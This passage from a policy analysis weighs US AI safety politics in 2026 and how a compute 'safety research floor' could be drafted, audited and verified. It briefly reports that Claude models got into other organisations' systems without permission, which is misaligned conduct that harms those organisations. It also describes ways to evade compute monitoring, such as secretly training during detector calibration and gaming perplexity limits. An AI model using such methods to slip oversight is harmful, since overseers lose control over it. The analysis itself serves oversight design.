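None of the four layers sets a minimum share of spending or compute for safety. The companies have to pay for the teams and the auditors, but they decide how much to spend. The accord creates no legal duties, although it leaves open turning the measures into law later.

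The accord includes outside evaluators, the first step of the plan Amodei had called for in September. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which is a modest form of coordination. The accord leaves out the slowdown and the antitrust waiver that Amodei had also wanted. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

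Two weeks earlier, Trump had mocked Amodei for pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He evidently didn't trust Amodei, but he signed an agreement with him once it was voluntary and left the companies in charge. His distrust therefore didn't rule out a safety measure, though it may have helped keep the agreement weak.

Recent incidents gave both sides a reason to act. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. But the incidents can't be the whole explanation, because the attack on Hugging Face and several other cases were already public when Trump called the danger a hoax. They probably created pressure to act, and the mild terms made this accord acceptable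 to him.

### A bill that asks for a pause

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the same month. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill meets two of the three tests for a backdoor pause, effect and intention, but not the third, concealment.

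Because nothing in the bill is hidden, its opponents attack its content rather than its sponsors' motives. The libertarian magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would make today's AI a crime, objecting to how broadly it defines superintelligence. People can settle that kind of dispute by reading the text, and the sponsors can answer it by changing a definition, whereas an accusation of bad faith is much harder to answer.

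The bill has not become law, but this is little evidence of whether honesty helps a proposal, because a secretive version would have failed too. Republicans controlled both houses, the midterm elections were less than two months away, and Garekar found that congressional leaders had no firm plans to regulate AI. After the elections, Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress.

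### Which explanation fits better?

The first explanation fits these cases badly. The most open requests, from the company heads and from Sanders and Casar, failed, but two state laws passed even though opponents suspected they would slow AI. Governments agreed to disclosure or voluntary controls, while the proposals that failed would have created serious liability, slowed development or banned it.

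No other single explanation accounts for every outcome either. Party control helps to explain why California and New York acted while Congress did not, but not why Newsom vetoed one bill in 2024 and signed the other in 2025, since Democrats ran California in both years. Companies lobbied hard against SB 1047 and it failed, but New York's bill passed, with smaller fines, despite determined opposition. Cost to the companies matches the outcomes best, though with only six cases, several of which influenced each other, that could partly be luck.

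Suspicion and lobbying are also hard to separate, because suspicion can lead people to fund lobbying. An investor who believes that a vast, well-funded movement wants to stop AI has a reason to give money to Leading the Future, which tells donors that such a movement exists. If the lobbying then weakens a bill, someone looking only at the bill's history would attribute the result to money. Nobody can tell from legislators' votes how much of that money depended on the belief. Still, many of the donors own or run the companies that would pay for costly rules, so they would have opposed such rules even from people they trusted completely.

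These cases suggest that the percentage and the source of the compute would matter more to a safety research floor's reception than how its backers described their motives. A 5% floor resembles the measures that governments have accepted, at least in cost, while a 25% floor taken from capabilities research would be more like those they have refused. Either would go further than SB 53 in one respect, because it would require companies to use their own resources in a particular way.

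### Did the fight over SB 1047 backfire?

Joshua Achiam, a longtime researcher at OpenAI, has argued that the fight over SB 1047 hurt the cause of AI safety. A counterargument is that the bill's opponents would have fought any safety proposal.

The order of events gives Achiam some support. Leading the Future, the biggest organised campaign against AI regulation, started in 2025, the year after the bill's veto, and its first target was the sponsor of a law that ended up much like SB 53. A bill with an off switch and legal liability may have persuaded technology investors that safety advocates were a threat worth spending money to oppose. If Wiener had begun with something like SB 53, he might have passed it a year earlier and made fewer enemies.

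But the hostility predates SB 1047. In 2023, before Wiener introduced the bill, Andreessen accused safety advocates of serving a campaign against technology, though they had no large bill of their own yet. Taking a milder approach later did little to reduce the hostility. OpenAI demanded Calvin's private messages about SB 53, and Leading the Future continued its campaign against Bores in 2026, after the governor had cut the fines in his bill.

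The reply to Achiam goes too far in treating all opponents alike. Andreessen objects to AI regulation in general, and a gentler bill would not have won him over. The companies have been more selective. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but denied that it had opposed SB 53, and Google, Meta and OpenAI all signed the accord. The content of a proposal clearly mattered to them, and a first bill they could tolerate might have kept some of their money and staff out of the later fights.

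In his response to the veto, Wiener said the debate had forced the major labs to be specific about the protections they could offer and had advanced the issue internationally. The sponsor of a failed bill could be expected to say this, but Newsom did commit in his veto message to working with the legislature on legislation, and he signed some a year later. It is impossible to know whether a milder bill in 2024 would have led to legislation sooner. Achiam's criticism is most persuasive as a warning that a demanding proposal that fails can leave behind an organised opposition that a later, more modest proposal has to face.

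### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, and the new Congress sits from January. Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, and some senators want a special committee on AI, according to Parekh. Governors who campaigned for tougher rules on data centres also won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, though people who dislike data centres are often worried about electricity prices rather than AI safety.

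The new Democratic majority will decide which bills get hearings and votes. Its committee chairs could also ask companies, under oath if necessary, how they divide their compute. Congress could therefore seriously examine a proposal for a safety research floor for the first time.

Passing a floor would be much harder. Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses, so Democrats would need a good number of Republican votes. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate before they reach him. A floor would have its best chance as part of a bill Trump wanted to sign, or if it wrote the accord's voluntary measures into law, since he has already signed on to those.

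The floor also lacks a powerful sponsor. In September Amodei, the company head who has argued most prominently for a law, suggested two ways of pacing AI: limiting the compute companies use for capabilities research, or blocking models that reach a given level of capability without adequate safety and security. By November he preferred the second, because it rewards companies for making models safer rather than merely slowing them down. He is now asking for tests of what models can do, not for rules on how companies divide their compute, such as a floor. Parekh points out that a cap on compute would directly reduce demand for chips, and that capability thresholds would not. A floor that companies met by buying chips would increase demand, so Nvidia might mind it less than a cap.

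His plan would also let the government block a training run inside a company, which Parekh compares to a licence to train. A 25% floor could look moderate by comparison, but opponents could equally attack both as parts of one slowdown.

OpenAI's position has also shifted. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. Brockman was one of the original donors to Leading the Future, so this is a considerable change. But neither man named a role for government, and a company that favours voluntary limits may still lobby against compulsory ones.

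State legislatures are still more likely than Congress to pass the first law setting a safety research floor. They passed SB 53 and the RAISE Act while Congress did nothing, and they don't need Trump's signature. But Trump has signed an order intended to curtail state AI laws, and Congress could override them with a federal law. Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz would let Congress override state rules on matters such as content labelling and deepfakes, but not on frontier AI. The outcome of that dispute will decide whether a state could adopt a safety research floor.

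## Can a floor be designed so that its effect on speed is open to view?

A legislature could write a safety research floor so that outsiders could see most of its effect on the speed of AI progress. The bill would have to state where the safety compute should come from, include an estimate of the delay, and require companies to report how they use their chips. Each of these requirements has drawbacks, and none would prove what the sponsors really want.

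### Reporting what the chips are doing

A promise about speed means little if nobody can check whether a company has cut its capabilities research. Dean and Larsen have drafted a scheme for this, which they call verified compute allocation disclosures. It has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who started it, the type of chip and the time it took. For research, the log also covers the code and data. For customers' requests, it shows which model answered and whether the company will train on the exchange.
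2. Staff and AI systems sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. They convert different chips into a common unit and estimate how much compute sat idle.
3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes about 30 projects that it didn't count as capabilities work, chosen at random but weighted by compute.
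4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The random sample is likely to include any large project. A mislabelled project that used 10% of the company's non-capabilities compute would have about a 96% chance of appearing in any one report. A project that used 1% would have only a 26% chance, though it would almost certainly appear within a year of fortnightly reports. But the company writes the descriptions, so a reader might see the project and still not recognise it as capabilities work.

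Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these figures where they can be penalized for false statements, and eventually alongside their financial results. They expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers more carefully if false ones could make those executives and boards liable. A company could still cheat if its executives lied, its staff misled the executives, or it did capabilities research on someone else's computers.

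They don't think the basic version could reliably verify a slowdown if companies tried to beat it. With much stronger auditing, they estimate that the error could be kept to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is larger than an entire 5% floor. The error matters less for a 25% floor. A company that claimed to have cut capabilities research from 64% to 43% of its compute might really be using 49%, and the delay would be about three months instead of four.

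Auditors may not have to rely entirely on the company's logs. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current drawn by a GPU (the main type of AI chip) while it was idle, training a model or running one. A detector built using only the idle and running measurements flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson used five methods to disguise it. When the chip switched between hidden training and permitted work, the detector caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

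This would be more useful for checking a minimum for customers than a minimum for safety, because safety researchers train models too, and an auditor probably can't tell from the current why someone is training a model. The detector can also fail silently if the company secretly trains models while the auditor is recording examples of permitted work. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

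### One set of figures, two opposite uses

Lifland argues that nearly every way of slowing AI needs disclosures like these, because a company could otherwise use unmonitored compute to break the rules. The disclosures would let a company prove to its rivals that it was slowing down, which Dean and Larsen hope would encourage them to do the same. But a company could also use the same report to reassure investors that a safety floor hadn't taken anything from capabilities research. Pause advocates and accelerationists therefore both have a reason to want the figures, although they hope for different results.

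Percentages alone could mislead both of them. If the company in Dean and Larsen's example met a 25% floor entirely by buying chips, with no change to its capabilities research, it would still report a fall from 64% to 50%, which looks like a large cut.

Companies would also have to report amounts, which they may regard as commercial secrets. An index could solve this by setting capabilities compute at 100 in the first report. The company that bought chips would stay at 100, while one that cut capabilities research to 43% of the same total would fall to 67. Readers could then see whether a company was slowing down without learning how many chips it owned.

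Lifland considers publication desirable but not essential, because an auditor could report privately to a regulator. Private reporting might be enough to enforce a rule, but it would do little to reassure an accelerationist who distrusts the regulator.

### Publishing the research instead of judging it

A floor depends on a definition of safety research more than a cap on capabilities research does. Westover and Sheffield point out that a regulator could, at the extreme, count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. A cap could still operate under that crude definition, but a floor couldn't, because no work would count towards it.

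The AI Futures Project's publication rule avoids the problem, because a company would gain little by passing off capabilities research as safety work if its competitors also got the results.

Researchers could withhold without asking only what had been agreed in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. They could ask an outside auditor to let them withhold more. The auditor would see the original records and make sure that any capabilities progress was made public. The government would adjust the rules until they produced safety progress without much capabilities progress, and only then raise the floor. Companies could also comply by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

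A publication requirement should appeal to people who see a floor as an investment, because other companies can use the published research. It also gives officials less power to decide whose research is worthy. The main drawback is that researchers may avoid using their company's latest code, since they would have to publish some of it, and their work may then be less relevant to the latest models. Published capabilities discoveries would also help rivals, including Chinese ones, so a company that misused its allowance on capabilities research might speed up everyone else.

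The group's other option is to keep the research private. Auditors would check that it was about safety and estimate how much it helped capabilities, and the government would adjust the floor to compensate. Companies would keep their secrets, but everyone would have to trust the auditors' judgement again.

### What else could a bill make explicit?

Publishing the expected delay is the simplest answer to the charge of concealment. A sponsor should give a range and its assumptions, since a 25% floor taken from capabilities research could cause a delay of three to six months depending on how fast compute grows. This would satisfy people who want to know the expected delay before they agree to the floor. However, opponents will quote the highest figure, and nobody will be able to confirm the estimate afterwards because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without the floor. The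 compute reports can only show whether companies did what the estimate assumed.

The bill should also state where the compute will come from. Taking it from customers would satisfy people who want the fastest possible progress, but customers would lose service and companies would lose revenue. Pause advocates would prefer to take it from capabilities research. Buying new chips might please both investors and chip makers, but a company whose compute triples every year is always buying chips, so the bill would need a way to identify the extra ones. It could count purchases beyond the spending plans the company had already given investors, though companies might then start announcing smaller plans.

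A fixed share makes the floor predictable, which should reassure anyone who fears that 5% will quietly become 50%. But the share may be too high for today's models and too low for later ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be dangerous, and moving resources to safety or to wider use of AI only if companies cross a threshold. IFP thinks this could help opposing camps compromise, because some of them disagree about whether AI research will speed up much. Sceptics who expect companies never to cross the threshold give up little by agreeing to it.

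However, companies may try to manipulate whatever measure triggers the increase. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) object that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text poorly and so look weaker than it was. A rising floor would need several measures to trigger increases, and a published maximum that only a new law could raise.

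If a floor had an expiry date, its supporters would have to win the argument again after a few years. This suits legislators who are willing to try a floor but don't want a permanent one. Pause advocates would worry that the floor might end just as AI became most dangerous, and companies may hesitate to build research teams they won't need later.

Exempting small developers is the best answer to people who suspect that large companies want to burden startups. But a sharp threshold would give a growing company a reason to stay just below it. The floor could instead apply only to compute above the threshold, just as a higher income tax rate applies only to income above a certain level. With a threshold of 100 units and a floor of 25%, a company with 120 units would have to devote a quarter of the last 20 to safety research, which is 5 units, or about 4% of its compute.

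The bill could also let an outside body decide what counts as safety research. This would satisfy people who don't trust companies to grade themselves, but only if the companies don't choose the body. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that in safety testing, companies either assess their own systems or pick the outside assessors, and it proposes an independent organisation to accredit and fund those assessors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that some American states have begun preparing for outside audits, and compares AI auditors to accounting firms. The comparison fits counting compute better than it fits judging whether a project is really about safety, and that judgment gives an official more room to favour one company over another.

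### Leicht's three ways to slow AI

A floor that takes compute from capabilities research is one of several ways to slow AI, each of which faces different political problems. Leicht divides these ways into three types in his November 2026 essay. Input limits reduce the resources used to make AI more capable. Safety gates are standards that a company must meet before it can continue, and speed limits restrict how much progress companies can make at a time. He thinks a lasting policy would use all three in sequence.

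Input limits are the easiest to win support for. Leicht observes that even accelerationists can like the idea of spending less compute on self-improving AI and more on good products. He connects this idea to Zuckerberg's proposal and to David Sacks's doubts about AI that improves itself. However, companies can game input limits.

Safety gates appeal to people who care about danger more than speed, and Amodei prefers them to limits on compute. But Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe. He expects auditors to approve risky models anyway because so much money is at stake, which would give companies official backing to continue. He also worries that auditors could favour some companies, or that a gate could stop development for too long. Accelerationists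 could reasonably share both of these worries. A sponsor also can't say in advance how much a gate will slow AI, because that depends on what the auditors decide.

A speed limit has a more predictable effect. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) drafts one in which a company registers a digital fingerprint of each new model with an auditor. For the next 10 days, a period that might later rise to 90, staff could use the model only for safety testing. Weaker models would be exempt, and the auditor could release a model early in an emergency. The AI Futures Project thinks a similar rule, which makes companies do their research with older models, could win over people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself, since they would expect the rule to slow progress very little.

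Leicht wants people to settle these details now, both because vague proposals invite accusations and because he expects politicians to start worrying about the speed of progress soon. Without a careful plan, he says, they will use blunt tools, such as shutting down a lab or two or banning new models. IFP gives the recent proposal to ban AI data centres as an example of a poorly designed response.

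This is why he thinks a moderate slowdown could suit accelerationists, if it prevents a harsher crackdown. Leicht adds in *Failing the Future* that each month without political action makes the eventual policies worse, and that supporters of AI could have no allies left by 2028.

The argument works only if a crackdown is likely and a milder rule would make it less likely. An accelerationist who expects public alarm to fade would have no reason to accept even a short delay. A serious accident at a company that had met its safety floor could still bring on the crackdown. If the company had met the floor by buying chips, society would have gained no time to adapt, and only the research itself would offer protection.

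### The same floor, drafted twice

Suppose two legislators each draft a bill with a 25% floor. One wants more safety research and doesn't want to slow AI, while the other openly wants a slowdown. The table shows the delays for the company in Dean and Larsen's example, assuming compute triples every year.

| Clause | Investment draft | Pacing draft |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To increase safety research that benefits the whole industry | To slow capabilities research and increase safety research |
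| Source of compute | Any source, with a tax credit for extra chips | Capabilities research, whose share must fall by as much as the safety share rises |
| Expected delay | None with extra chips, up to about four months otherwise | About four months at 25%, and about nine at 40% |
| What counts | Research that the company publishes | Work that an outside body says does little for capabilities |
| Changes to the share | Fixed at 25% | Rises to 40% if models reach a stated level of capability |
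| Expiry | After five years, so that companies can build research teams | After two years, with compute returning to capabilities research in stages |

Both drafts would exempt small developers and require the same audited reports, including the index of capabilities compute.

The source clause is the most revealing. Under the investment draft, the company in the example could keep its capabilities research intact by buying 28% more compute. Under the pacing draft it would need 49% more, because the capabilities share would stay at 43% however many chips it bought. The tax credit would cost the public money, but it makes sense if the first legislator only wants research, and much less sense for the second, since it would help companies escape the delay.

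Each legislator's purpose also shapes the clauses on what research counts. The first can accept research that improves both safety and capabilities, as long as everyone benefits from it. Counting such research would defeat part of the second legislator's purpose. The staged ending matters only to the second legislator, because a sudden return of compute to capabilities research could cause the burst of progress that the bill was meant to prevent.

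An opponent who suspected the first legislator of secretly wanting a slowdown could propose an amendment requiring companies to buy extra chips for safety research and forbidding them to cut capabilities research. A legislator who cared only about safety research would have little reason to object, apart from the cost. A refusal wouldn't prove a hidden motive, but the legislator would have to explain the refusal.

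The pacing draft would lose some votes that the investment draft would win. But it would give opponents less to expose, because they could argue only about whether a delay of four or nine months was worth it.

### Distrust of the sponsors

Some opponents wouldn't trust either draft, because they object to the people behind it. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) argues that the leading companies may sincerely want to slow down, but that slowing down would also help them strategically. Better drafting can't change that. Amodei writes that even when Anthropic supports well-considered regulation, people accuse it of hype, "doomerism" or trying to capture the regulator.

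Opponents also rightly point out that a later legislature can raise a fixed share or renew a law that was supposed to expire. The AI Futures Project hopes that a first slowdown will make the next one easier, and Lifland openly wants a pause. An accelerationist therefore has reason to vote against a 5% floor, even if nothing in the bill is hidden.

A good design can still reduce how much people have to trust the sponsors. If a sponsor promises that a floor won't slow AI and the index falls to 67, everyone will see that companies have cut capabilities research by a third. People would have to trust the auditor instead, which is difficult when Sacks already doubts the independence of METR, the best-known candidate. The AI Futures Project mentions representatives of other companies as possible auditors. A legislature could also let opponents of the floor nominate some of the auditors, much as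 rival parties send observers to an election count.

That wouldn't persuade someone who thinks the government shouldn't tell companies how to use their computers. But it could help with legislators who would accept a known delay and mainly fear a larger, undisclosed one.
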